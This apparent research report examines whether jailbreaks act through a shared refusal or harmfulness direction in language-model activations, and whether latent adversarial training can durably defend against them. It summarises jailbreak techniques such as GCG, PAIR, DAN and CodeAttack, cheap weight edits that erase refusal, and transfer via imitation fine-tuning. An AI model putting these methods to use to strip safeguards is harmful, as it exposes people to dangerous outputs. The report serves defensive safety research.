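# Does a Shared Internal Direction Behind Jailbreaks Make Latent Adversarial Training Durable?

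## The argument and the concepts it rests on

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is a way to make a language model refuse harmful requests more reliably. During training, developers deliberately disturb the numbers the model computes internally and train it to refuse anyway. In 2024, several research groups reported that differently worded jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get forbidden answers out of chatbots, have much the same effect inside a model. They weaken an internal signal associated with harmfulness or refusal. The hope that LAT could be a lasting defense draws on this finding, because a model that refuses even without that signal might withstand jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

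### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model first learns from a very large body of text to assign probabilities to the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. At that stage it will continue a question about explosives as readily as one about bread. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of material, so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful ones. Some developers use example answers, and others use comparisons between better and worse answers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open chat models covering both approaches. Without interference, these models refused nearly every harmful request in the test set.

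A model that refuses a request may still be able to answer it. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, cite research indicating that fine-tuning mostly suppresses unwanted capabilities rather than removing them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks hide the request in a role-play or in computer code, some translate it into a language that is rare in the training data, and some append a string of near-gibberish that a search program found. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, count 116 distinct attacks. They add that current models resist plainly worded harmful requests better than the models on which researchers first studied many of these attacks, but that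 a model that resists such requests can still be vulnerable to jailbreaks.

### Activations, the residual stream and directions

Between its input and its output a network computes long vectors of numbers, its activations. The space they lie in is the latent space, and in a small modern chat model it has around four thousand dimensions. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as a vector standing for the token itself, and every layer $l$ adds two results to it:

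$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

Here $a$ comes from the attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m$ from a small network that works on each position separately. These components only add to the stream, so researchers can separate it into their individual contributions. With layers numbered from zero, *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) counts $2l+1$ contributions upstream of layer $l$, so the vector entering layer 12 is the sum of 25 contributions.

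Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions in this space: the further an activation reaches along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. To find a direction for refusal, Arditi and colleagues average the activations on harmful requests, average those on harmless requests, and subtract:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h(x)$$

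If each activation were only two numbers, two harmful requests might give (10, 5) and (2, 7), with mean (6, 6), and two harmless ones (2, 3) and (4, 1), with mean (3, 2). The difference in means is $r = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, so the unit vector in the same direction is $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. In the real calculation, Arditi and colleagues used 128 requests of each kind and computed one candidate direction for each combination of layer and token position between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. They kept the candidate that controlled refusal best.

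This vector is called the refusal direction, but two papers that use the term may have measured somewhat different things. A chat model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so a contrast between the two groups mixes whether a request is harmful with whether the model will refuse it. To separate the two, researchers look for a harmfulness direction, a vector that tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful, regardless of how it then responds. Papers also differ in which prompts they contrast. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for example, compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not.

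Projection tells how much of an activation lies along the direction. For the harmful request at (10, 5), the dot product with $\hat r$ is $10 \times 0.6 + 5 \times 0.8 = 10$, so the component along the direction is $10\,\hat r = (6, 8)$. Directional ablation subtracts that component while the model runs:

$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r = (10, 5) - (6, 8) = (4, -3)$$

The component along $\hat r$ is now zero, but the harmless mean (3, 2) has a component of 3.4, so the result does not quite look harmless. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) report that performance suffered in early trials when they set the component to zero. For their analysis of attacks, they reset it to the harmless average instead.

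Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way, from 1 (identical) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite):

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Suppose a request's activation is at (10, 5), and a jailbreak that rewords the request moves it to (6, 2), a shift of (−4, −3). If the reversed refusal direction is (−3, −4), the cosine between the shift and that direction is $(12 + 12)/(5 \times 5) = 0.96$. Another rewording of the original request moves the activation to (14, 2). That shift, (4, −3), has the same length, but its cosine with the reversed refusal direction is 0.

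In thousands of dimensions, two random vectors are almost always close to perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.3 between a shift and the direction is far above chance. The square of the cosine is the share of the shift's squared length that lies along the direction, which in this case is 9 percent. A cosine far above chance therefore doesn't show that the shift is mostly along the direction.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

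Adversarial training means training a model on the inputs or perturbations found to harm its behavior most. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

The inner step takes an input $x$ with correct answer $y$ and searches an allowed set $S$ for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximizes the loss $L$, which measures how wrong the output is. The outer step adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce this worst-case loss, averaged over the data. Training alternates between the two steps.

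Minimizing the worst-case loss over $S$ is attractive because, if that loss is small, no perturbation in $S$ makes the model fail, even one that no attacker has thought of. This guarantee doesn't cover perturbations outside $S$, and it assumes that the inner search found the worst case, which in practice nobody can compute exactly.

Searching for adversarial inputs is fairly easy with images, because an attacker can nudge each pixel along a gradient. The search is harder with text, which comes in discrete tokens. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is the best-known attack that uses gradients to search for text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to find a string of 20 tokens. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) adds that because the search is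 so hard, it is unclear how anyone would check that a model had become robust to adversarial text.

LAT keeps the two-step loop but perturbs the activations instead of the input. Activations are continuous, so the inner search can follow gradients again, and it doesn't have to find text that would produce the perturbation.

### Three threat models

A threat model specifies what an attacker can see and change, and what resources the attacker has. Three threat models matter for LAT, and they differ mainly in what the attacker can change.

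An attacker limited to text can only send prompts to the model, like any user of a commercial chatbot. Such attackers can differ in what they see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who see only the replies, those who also see the model's probabilities for each token, and those who can inspect the entire network. Someone who studies an open model's parameters to write a better prompt is still attacking through text.

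An attacker who controls the input embeddings can do more than one who only chooses tokens. A model first converts each token into a vector, its embedding, and since the vocabulary is finite, only a finite number of vectors correspond to tokens. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who can feed in any vectors, of any size. This requires running the model on one's own hardware, so it concerns open-weight models, whose parameters are public.

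An attacker who controls a model's activations or weights can edit its computation directly. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls this model tampering. It is a risk for open models, leaked models, and models that a company lets its customers fine-tune.

An attacker who controls a model's embeddings can do anything a text attacker can, and one who controls its activations can do anything either of them can. A defense that fails against text attacks therefore fails against all three, but one that fails against activation attacks may still hold against text. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) hold that an attack outside a defense's stated threat model does not count as breaking it. This matters for latent adversarial training (LAT) because Casper, Schulze and colleagues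 (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, train under perturbed activations but say explicitly that they are not defending against an attacker with access to the activations. They want to protect against failures that developers did not foresee, including jailbreaks.

### What "durable" means

In this report, a defense is durable if it keeps attack success low against new adaptive attackers, within a stated threat model and without heavy over-refusal. An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack against it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) set this standard for image-classifier defenses, requiring a strong defense to resist future attacks within its threat model as well as existing ones.

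The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. It can mislead when a paper reports it separately for each attack. If two attacks each succeed on a different 30 percent of requests, an attacker who tries both succeeds on 60 percent. *Obfuscated Gradients* therefore recommends scoring each test case by the attack that does best on it. The attacker's computing budget also matters. Nasr and colleagues would not consider a defense truly computationally secure if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in a day.

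The definition includes over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. It sets no threshold for "low" or "heavy," so a percentage means little without the attack budget and an undefended model's result for comparison.

### The argument in four premises

The inference from a shared direction to a durable defense needs four premises:

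1. Many jailbreaks act along one shared direction.
2. Perturbing activations in training covers that effect.
3. The trained model has no other cheap route to harmful output.
4. Whatever text can do to the activations lies within what training covered.

Yu and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument. They report that four quite different attack methods shift activations against the refusal direction, and conclude that the attacks share a universal mechanism. They therefore propose refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), which trains a model to refuse harmful requests while its refusal direction is missing. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, describe the shared mechanism more cautiously, as something that diverse jailbreaks "may exploit." LAT in general depends less on a shared mechanism. Casper and colleagues motivated the method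 by the idea that a network's inner layers represent concepts more compactly than its input does, which could be true even if jailbreaks worked through many directions.

Researchers can test for a shared direction in two ways. They can compare how different jailbreaks shift activations, and they can remove or restore the direction to see whether refusal changes. Researchers need to interpret average shifts carefully, because averages over several hundred prompts can align across jailbreaks even when the shifts for individual prompts vary widely. The title of *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) shows that the premise is in dispute.

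Testing whether perturbed activations cover the effect of jailbreaks requires training a model with them, then attacking it with jailbreaks not used in training. Yu and colleagues also argue more directly that removing the refusal direction is close to the worst possible perturbation. However, they ranked the direction against 99 random vectors, which are much weaker attacks than vectors found by optimization. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that existing methods build a single perturbation at each training step. In their view, this brings out one kind of harmful behavior, typically plain compliance, while real jailbreaks also produce role-play, code and answers in other languages.

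The argument depends heavily on the premise about other routes, which is hard to test by measuring ordinary models. Attacks on an undefended model may all weaken the same signal because nothing else works, or because this is the easiest method and attackers needed no other. Sheshadri and colleagues hope that LAT removes the circuitry behind the unwanted behavior. If it does, few routes should remain. Yu and colleagues found that GCG could still break their ReFAT-trained model with prompts that drew it into Italian or slang, which are far from the English instructions they had used to compute the direction. Evidence can come from examining what training does to the refusal direction, and from adaptive attacks on the finished model. Research on image classifiers provides a longer record, since researchers there also found shared weaknesses, in the form of universal perturbations (one small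 change that makes a classifier err on most inputs it is added to), and tried to train them away.

The premise requires every harmful effect of text to fall inside the region that LAT trains on. Casper and colleagues note that no real input can produce some of the activations in that region, so in one respect the training is harsher than it needs to be, but it does not follow that the region covers every harmful effect of text. In the two-number example, suppose training covered all shifts of length up to 3 around the request at (10, 5). The jailbreak that moves the request to (6, 2) is a shift of length 5, so it lands outside the region. If training instead only removed the component along $\hat r$, it would not cover the shift (4, −3), which leaves that component unchanged. A long jailbreak also adds tokens, and with them activations at positions that the original request did not have.

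Che and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on this match. Across 65 models from which they had tried to erase knowledge of hazardous biology, attacks on activations tended to succeed on the same models as text attacks that had not been used in training. But only attacks that fine-tuned the weights reliably did better than text attacks, and LAT does not train against fine-tuning. The more direct test is to have people and programs search for text that jailbreaks both models trained with LAT and the systems that companies deploy.

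## Measurements of how jailbreaks change a model's activations

Researchers measure a jailbreak's effect by running the model on a plain harmful request and on the same request with the jailbreak applied. They record the activations at the end of each prompt and subtract the plain request's activations from the jailbroken one's to get the shift the jailbreak caused. If many jailbreaks act along one shared direction, their shifts should point the same way, opposite to the directions that represent harmfulness or refusal. These measurements show which signals change when a jailbreak succeeds, but not whether those changes made the model comply.

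### How closely the shifts agree

Ball and colleagues tested 26 types of jailbreak, the most of any study that looked for a common shift, using 352 harmful requests and seven open chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Most of the types need only the ability to send text. They include role-play as an amoral character, demands for a particular style or format, and requests split into pieces. The set also includes GCG, which needs the model's gradients. The main analysis covers four models that are fairly easy to jailbreak and uses the 12 to 14 types that worked on each. On Vicuna 13B, one of the four, those types' success rates ranged from 26 to 97 percent.

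For each type of jailbreak, the researchers averaged the shift in activations over 282 requests at a middle layer of the model, and called the result a jailbreak vector. All the cosines between jailbreak vectors were positive, with means between 0.49 and 0.66. Activations in language models tend to point in similar directions, which could produce such cosines by itself, so the researchers added two control vectors. One came from translating the requests into Italian, which did not jailbreak the models, and the other represented happiness. Both had much lower cosines with the jailbreak vectors. However, most jailbreaks also surround the request with a lot of extra text, which neither control does, so part of the similarity could reflect that text.

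The researchers also computed a harmfulness vector by contrasting harmful questions with harmless rewrites that kept most of the wording. On every model except MPT 7B, the jailbreak vectors pointed moderately against the harmfulness vector. Removing the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors left them almost as similar to each other as before, so their similarity comes mostly from something other than harmfulness.

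Yu and colleagues compared the shifts with the reversed refusal direction in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They tested four attacks: GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a fixed set of prompts written by people. PAIR uses a second language model to repeatedly rewrite the request based on the replies, and AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. The researchers averaged the shifts at each layer, using only the prompts that succeeded. For all four attacks, the average shift aligned with the reversed refusal direction in all but the earliest layers, with cosines they describe as significantly higher than chance.

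That is a low bar, because in 4,096 dimensions a cosine of 0.1 is well above chance, yet it leaves 99 percent of the shift's squared length in other directions. The researchers also plotted the shifts on a plane, where the arrows for the attacks run close to the arrow from harmful to harmless requests. But they fitted this plane to ordinary harmful and harmless requests, so the plot may not show parts of a shift that are unrelated to that contrast.

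Some of the averages may also be based on very few prompts. In the paper's main evaluation, AutoDAN succeeded on only about 2 percent of requests to the original Llama-3-8B. If its success rate was similar on the 400 requests in the shift analysis, its average for that model is based on about eight prompts.

### Whether losing the harmfulness signal explains success

Ball and colleagues found no clear relation between how much a type of jailbreak lowers the harmfulness signal and how often it succeeds, although one would be expected if jailbreaks work by making a request look less harmful. The two types that lowered the signal most were asking for a poem and burying the request among distracting tasks, but poems succeeded on only 33 percent of requests on Vicuna 13B. Role-play as an evil confidant lowered the signal relatively little on Qwen1.5 14B and succeeded on about 96 percent of requests.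 The researchers suggest that a model may recognize a request as harmful and still not refuse, for instance because its training to follow instructions outweighs its training to refuse.

The poems are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers measured the drop in the harmfulness signal only on prompts that succeeded. The poems that failed may have lowered the signal less. The evil-confidant result is harder to reconcile with the theory, because that jailbreak lowered the signal only slightly and still succeeded almost every time.

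In the same study, the researchers tested what the vectors do by taking jailbreak prompts that had worked and subtracting a jailbreak vector, often from a different type, at every token position while the model ran. The success rate, averaged over jailbreak types, fell from 100 percent to between 0 and 14 percent, depending on the vector and the model. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left it between 57 and 71 percent. Even subtracting the vector from GCG, whose added strings are gibberish, stopped every jailbreak on the three models where the researchers tried it. They then repeated the test with the harmfulness component removed from each vector.

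| Model | Success after subtracting a jailbreak vector | After subtracting it without its harmfulness component | After subtracting a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

On the first three models, removing the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors greatly weakened their effect but barely changed the cosines between them. The vectors' similarity therefore comes mostly from something other than the component that stops jailbreaks, so a high cosine between two jailbreak vectors is poor evidence that the jailbreaks work the same way. On MPT 7B, the harmfulness component hardly mattered, so whatever its jailbreak vectors share must be something else.

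The test also doesn't prove that the jailbreaks worked through the shared component. Subtracting a jailbreak vector pushes most of these models' activations toward harmfulness, and a strong enough push in that direction can make a model refuse even harmless questions. The subtraction might therefore stop a jailbreak that had worked in some other way. It also did general damage. Qwen1.5 14B, which had the cleanest results in the table, lost 16 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

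### Attacks that change different signals

*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines how a jailbreak's effect develops from layer to layer. The researchers applied seven attacks to five Llama and Vicuna models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. At each layer they trained probes, small classifiers that predict from the activations whether a prompt is harmful or safe. On Llama-2-7B, the probes were nearly 99 percent accurate on ordinary prompts from about the tenth layer onward.

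The researchers then applied the probes to successful jailbreaks. In roughly the first ten layers, the probes classified most of the attacks as safe, and the researchers conclude that deceiving the model about harmfulness is the core mechanism of all the attacks. But the probes are less accurate in those layers than in later ones, so this is the least reliable part of the evidence.

In the last ten layers, prompts from three of the attacks still look safe on Llama-2-7B: ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and places it inside a task such as filling in a table; CodeChameleon, which turns the request into code completion; and DeepInception, which uses nested fiction. Prompts from PAIR and AutoDAN, however, look harmful again by the final layers, even though the model answers them.

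He and colleagues also traced refusal to individual attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention component. In Llama-2-7B, one head (the refusal head) contributes most to refusing harmful requests, and another (the affirmation head) contributes most to answering safe ones. The table shows each head's activity, scaled so that the refusal head scores 1 on a plain harmful request and the affirmation head scores 1 on a safe request.

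| Prompt to Llama-2-7B | Refusal head | Affirmation head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, no jailbreak | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Safe request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| GCG | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| AutoDAN | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| CodeChameleon | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzzer (mutates prompts written by people) | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The measurements by He and colleagues don't support their summary that every attack suppresses refusal and enhances affirmation to differing degrees. GCG and PAIR leave the refusal head at almost the same level as a plain harmful request does, and AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer barely raise the affirmation head. The pattern also depends on the model. GPTFuzzer reduces the refusal head to 0.28 on Llama-2-7B but only to 0.87 on Llama-3-8B.

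Across individual prompts, the researchers found correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between the probe's safety score for a jailbreak and how far the jailbreak moves the two heads. Squared, these values mean that one measure accounts for about 40 to 60 percent of the variation in the other, so the prompts share a tendency but vary a lot around it.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured harmfulness and refusal separately. Both of their directions come from contrasting harmful with harmless prompts, but at different positions. They took the harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and the refusal direction at the formatting tokens that follow it. (The experiments that justify treating these as two separate signals come in the next section.) They then projected three kinds of successful jailbreak onto both directions in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B:

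- DAN, which gives the model an unrestricted persona, lowered refusal and left harmfulness high.
- PAIR did the opposite. It left refusal active and pushed harmfulness below zero.
- CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, lowered both, so that its prompts looked much like harmless ones.

In the paper's main evaluation of the undefended Llama model, PAIR succeeded on 47 percent of requests and CodeAttack on 35 percent. All three attacks need only text access.

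A defense designed only for the loss of refusal would therefore miss what PAIR does on this model. The separation is less clear on the second model, Qwen-2.5-7B, where DAN and PAIR both kept moderate to high values on both directions, while CodeAttack again looked harmless on both.

Three studies of PAIR found three different results. Yu and colleagues found that it moves activations against the refusal direction, He and colleagues found the refusal head fully active, and Chua and colleagues found refusal active but harmfulness reversed. Differences in measurement may explain part of this. Yu and colleagues took their refusal direction at the last token of the user's turn, which may be nearer to the position where Chua and colleagues measured harmfulness. If so, both groups may have measured the same loss of the harmfulness signal but labeled it differently. The probes on Llama-2-7B still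 classified PAIR prompts as harmful in the final layers, which is harder to explain. The models differ, and PAIR writes new prompts for each model it attacks, so its effect on activations may vary between models.

### What happens during the answer

The measurements described so far cover activations only up to the end of the prompt. Chua and colleagues also computed harmfulness and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of replies. With DAN and PAIR, both signals recovered to about their level in other harmful answers while the model was writing its reply, but with CodeAttack they recovered only in part. The researchers conclude that the model detects that its answer is harmful, but too late to change course.

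They plotted each kind of prompt at the token where its signal peaked, so the result shows that the signals return at some point in the answer, but not that they stay high throughout. He and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in an example of an AutoDAN prompt on Llama-2-7B. The refusal signal was strong at the start and the model began by refusing, but the signal then faded and the model supplied the harmful content. A defense that acts only at the end of the prompt could miss both patterns.

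Chua and colleagues used these findings to build a defense, also called HARC, which fine-tunes a model so that harmfulness and refusal rise together in both prompt and answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the average success rate of four attacks from 43 to 9 percent. However, CodeAttack still succeeded on 29 percent of requests, and the researchers tested no adaptive attacks.

### Whether success looks the same from one attack to another

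Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) challenge the shared direction more directly in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They asked whether the activations that predict success for some attacks also predict it for others. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and ran them on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The median method succeeded between 2 and 26 percent of the time, depending on the model, though the best method exceeded 90 percent on one of them.

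They trained probes to predict from the last token of the prompt whether an attempt would succeed. Some probes were linear, so they used a single direction, and others were small neural networks that can detect more complicated patterns. Guessing would be 50 percent accurate. On attacks that were also in the training data, the probes were more than 80 percent accurate for three models and at least 70 percent for the other two.

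The researchers then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each attack in turn. Mean accuracy was typically below 70 percent, and for many of the left-out attacks it was worse than guessing. Only a small share of the probes exceeded 80 percent. Neural network probes did not solve the problem, so the failure isn't only because the probes were linear. The probes transferred well only in the Mistral model, which was also the only one of the five without explicit safety fine-tuning.

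When the researchers used the neural-network probes to push activations toward predicted jailbreak success, the models complied with harmful requests more often. These pushes worked better than pushes along the linear probe's single direction. The researchers conclude that different attacks exploit distinct, nonlinear features, but say a universal feature could still exist in a form their probes can't detect.

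The probes could also transfer poorly even if every attack worked by the same mechanism. Some attacks succeed far more often than others, so a probe can predict success fairly well on the attacks it was trained on just by detecting which one produced the prompt. That doesn't help it predict whether a new attack will succeed.

Still, the result exposes a gap in the evidence for a shared direction. The 282 pairs behind each of Ball and colleagues' jailbreak vectors include attempts that failed. Asking for a poem succeeded on about 115 of the 352 requests on Vicuna 13B, so at least 167 of the pairs behind the poem vector must be failures. That vector therefore measures how asking for a poem changes the activations, whether or not the model complies. Kirch and colleagues instead looked for what separates successful attempts from failed ones. Jailbreaks could share a large average shift and still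 depend on something specific to each attack to succeed. In that case, training against the shift alone would solve only part of the problem.

### Jailbreaks that work on several models

Attackers often develop a jailbreak on an open model and then use it on another one. If that works, the two models must share a weakness. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested when jailbreaks transfer between models, using 20 open Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, giving 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten answers to each prompt from each model.

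The researchers compared the models' activations on 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in each of two models, and measured the models' similarity by how much the two lists overlapped. They measured transfer by how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. Among the 380 ordered pairs of models, highly similar pairs never showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for strong transfer.

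An experiment supports a causal link. The researchers fine-tuned one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions, and included some of the imitator's own refusals to preserve its safety training. When Qwen-2.5 14B imitated Gemma-2 27B, their similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means they went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbors on their lists to sharing about 59. In all three pairs tested, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated. An attacker could do this with nothing from the target except its answers to harmless questions.

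Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text, rather than succeeding merely because safety training missed some unusual inputs. This fits the idea of a shared weakness, but their results show a weakness shared across models, where one jailbreak can affect many of them. The argument for LAT depends on different jailbreaks affecting the same model in the same way, which a similarity score based on harmless prompts can't show.

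Nor does a shared weakness mean that a harmful vector can be copied from one model to another. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain why with two networks that compute the same function in different internal coordinates. The first turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ and reads its output off along a vector $w$. The second uses the same representation transformed by an invertible matrix $Q$, and compensates when it reads off the output:

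$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x), \qquad \tilde f(x) = (Q^{T} w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

Since the outputs are identical for every input, any change to the input changes both networks' outputs by the same amount. But adding a perturbation $\delta$ to the representation changes the first network's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$, which can be completely different. For example, suppose the first network's output is the first of two coordinates, and the second network has the coordinates swapped, so its output is the second. Adding 3 to the first coordinate changes the first network's output by 3 and the second's by 0. If $Q$ is a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the best perturbation against the first network has on average about 1.2 percent as much effect on the second, and that effect is as likely to be in the opposite direction as in the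 same one.

The researchers then tested real language models with an attack that requires control of the input embeddings. They optimized 80 embedding vectors to jailbreak one model and gave them to other models of the same width. Across eight models and five attempts on each, the vectors mostly failed to make the other models more harmful, but attacks did transfer between models whose internal geometry was closely aligned.

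The two transfer studies are compatible because two models can arrange prompts in the same pattern while using different coordinates, and comparing lists of neighbors ignores rotations. The failure of copied vectors is not an obstacle for LAT, which perturbs each model in that model's own coordinates. But the failure does mean that a jailbreak's success on several models is not evidence that it moves them all along one common vector. For example, every text attack that works on one of Gupta and colleagues' two networks also works on the other, though the networks need not share any direction.

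### What average shifts leave out

Averaging can greatly exaggerate how alike jailbreaks are. Suppose two jailbreaks both cause the same shift of length 1 on every request, plus scatter of length 3 in an unrelated direction each time. On a single request, the cosine between the two total shifts is then about $1/(1+9) = 0.1$. Averaging over 282 requests divides the squared length of the scatter by 282, so the cosine between the two averages is about $1/(1+9/282) = 0.97$. The averages therefore give little information about the individual prompts that a defense has to withstand.

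The cosines between jailbreak vectors were well below 0.97. Each average covers so many requests that random scatter probably can't explain much of the gap, so the types must also differ systematically. Ball and colleagues saw these differences directly in the 2024 version of their study. They plotted the shifts for individual prompts along the two directions of greatest variation, and each type of jailbreak formed its own cluster. This was true even of GCG, which uses a different string for every request. When two vectors have a cosine of 0.49 to 0.66, only 24 to 44 percent of the squared length of one lies along the other.

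The choice of jailbreaks also matters, because nearly all of them were developed against models not trained to keep refusing when this signal weakens. The collection may therefore mostly show the easiest method of attack. Ball and colleagues also left out encoded requests and multi-turn conversations. This could bias the result toward a common mechanism, since CodeAttack, which disguises the request as code, was the clearest outlier in Chua and colleagues' measurements.

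Ball and colleagues included three Llama models because they had stronger safety training. Most of the collected jailbreaks succeeded on fewer than 20 percent of requests to these models, which left two working jailbreak types to compare on two of the models and three on the other. All of these studies measured shifts in open models, because outside researchers can't read the activations of commercial systems, and none of the models had more than 14 billion parameters.

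## Experiments that remove or restore the refusal direction

Interventions can test whether a weaker refusal signal makes a jailbroken model comply, which measurements alone cannot do. Researchers edit one component of the activations while the model runs, leave the prompt unchanged, and check whether the answer differs. If the model stops refusing when they remove a direction, its refusals depended on that direction. They can also add the direction while the model reads harmless requests, and if it starts refusing them, the direction is enough to cause refusal. Both tests need a control, usually a random direction of the same size, because a large edit to almost any part of a network can change its output.

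### Removing and adding one direction

Arditi and colleagues also used interventions to choose the refusal direction. They tried each candidate on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, checking whether removing it stopped refusals, whether adding it caused them, and whether the model's behavior otherwise stayed the same. They then tested the chosen direction on new requests. The models had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters.

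Erasing the refusal direction's component at every layer and token position prevented the models from representing it. Refusals of harmful requests fell sharply, and the models gave harmful answers instead. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Someone with access to the weights can make the removal permanent by editing every matrix that writes to the residual stream. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this edit cost less than $5 in computing. The researchers compared the edited models with unedited models attacked with GCG. They ran every model with its default system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, and also tested the edited models without it. These are the attack success rates for the five models with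 results on both attacks.

| Model | Direction removed | Direction removed, no system prompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |

The Llama-2 results with the system prompt don't fit the claim that refusal depends on one direction. Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to only 4.4 percent of requests after the direction was removed, but to 36 percent under GCG, which changes only the prompt text. GCG must therefore affect this model in some way that removing the direction doesn't. The direction may be a better fit for prompts without a system prompt, but a defense trained only against its removal would still not cover GCG's other effect.

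A later replication also had mixed results. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) edited the weights of three models to remove one direction. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 57.5 percent to zero on OLMo-3-7B and from 100 percent to zero on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90 to 47.5 percent on Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result may reflect a weaker edit, since the replication edited one layer and Arditi and colleagues edited all of them.

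The effect also depends on how the direction is removed. When Reblitz-Richardson instead erased it from OLMo's activations after one layer, the model changed its decision on 50 of 100 harmful requests, but 33 of those changes were from complying to refusing, the opposite of the expected effect. Random directions of the same size changed no decisions, so the refusal direction does influence whether the model refuses.

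Arditi and colleagues also studied how an adversarial suffix, a string added to the end of a request, affects the refusal signal. They appended one suffix that reliably jailbroke Qwen 1.8B to 128 harmful requests. The signal at the last token fell to about its level on harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that contribute most to the signal normally attend to the harmful instruction, but with the adversarial suffix they attended mostly to the suffix. This describes one way text can lower the signal. However, the researchers measured only one suffix on one small model, and they did not restore the signal to see whether refusal returned.

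### The restoration test

Yu and colleagues did put it back. They took the successful prompts from the four attacks whose shifts they had measured, and ran them again on the same three models while fixing the refusal component at its average for the original harmful requests:

$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r + \bar r$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average component along $\hat r$ for harmful requests without a jailbreak. In the earlier two-number example, the jailbroken activation (6, 2) has a component of 5.2 along $\hat r$, and the harmful mean (6, 6) has a component of 8.4. Restoration replaces the 5.2 with 8.4, which moves the activation to about (7.9, 4.6) and leaves its component perpendicular to $\hat r$ unchanged.

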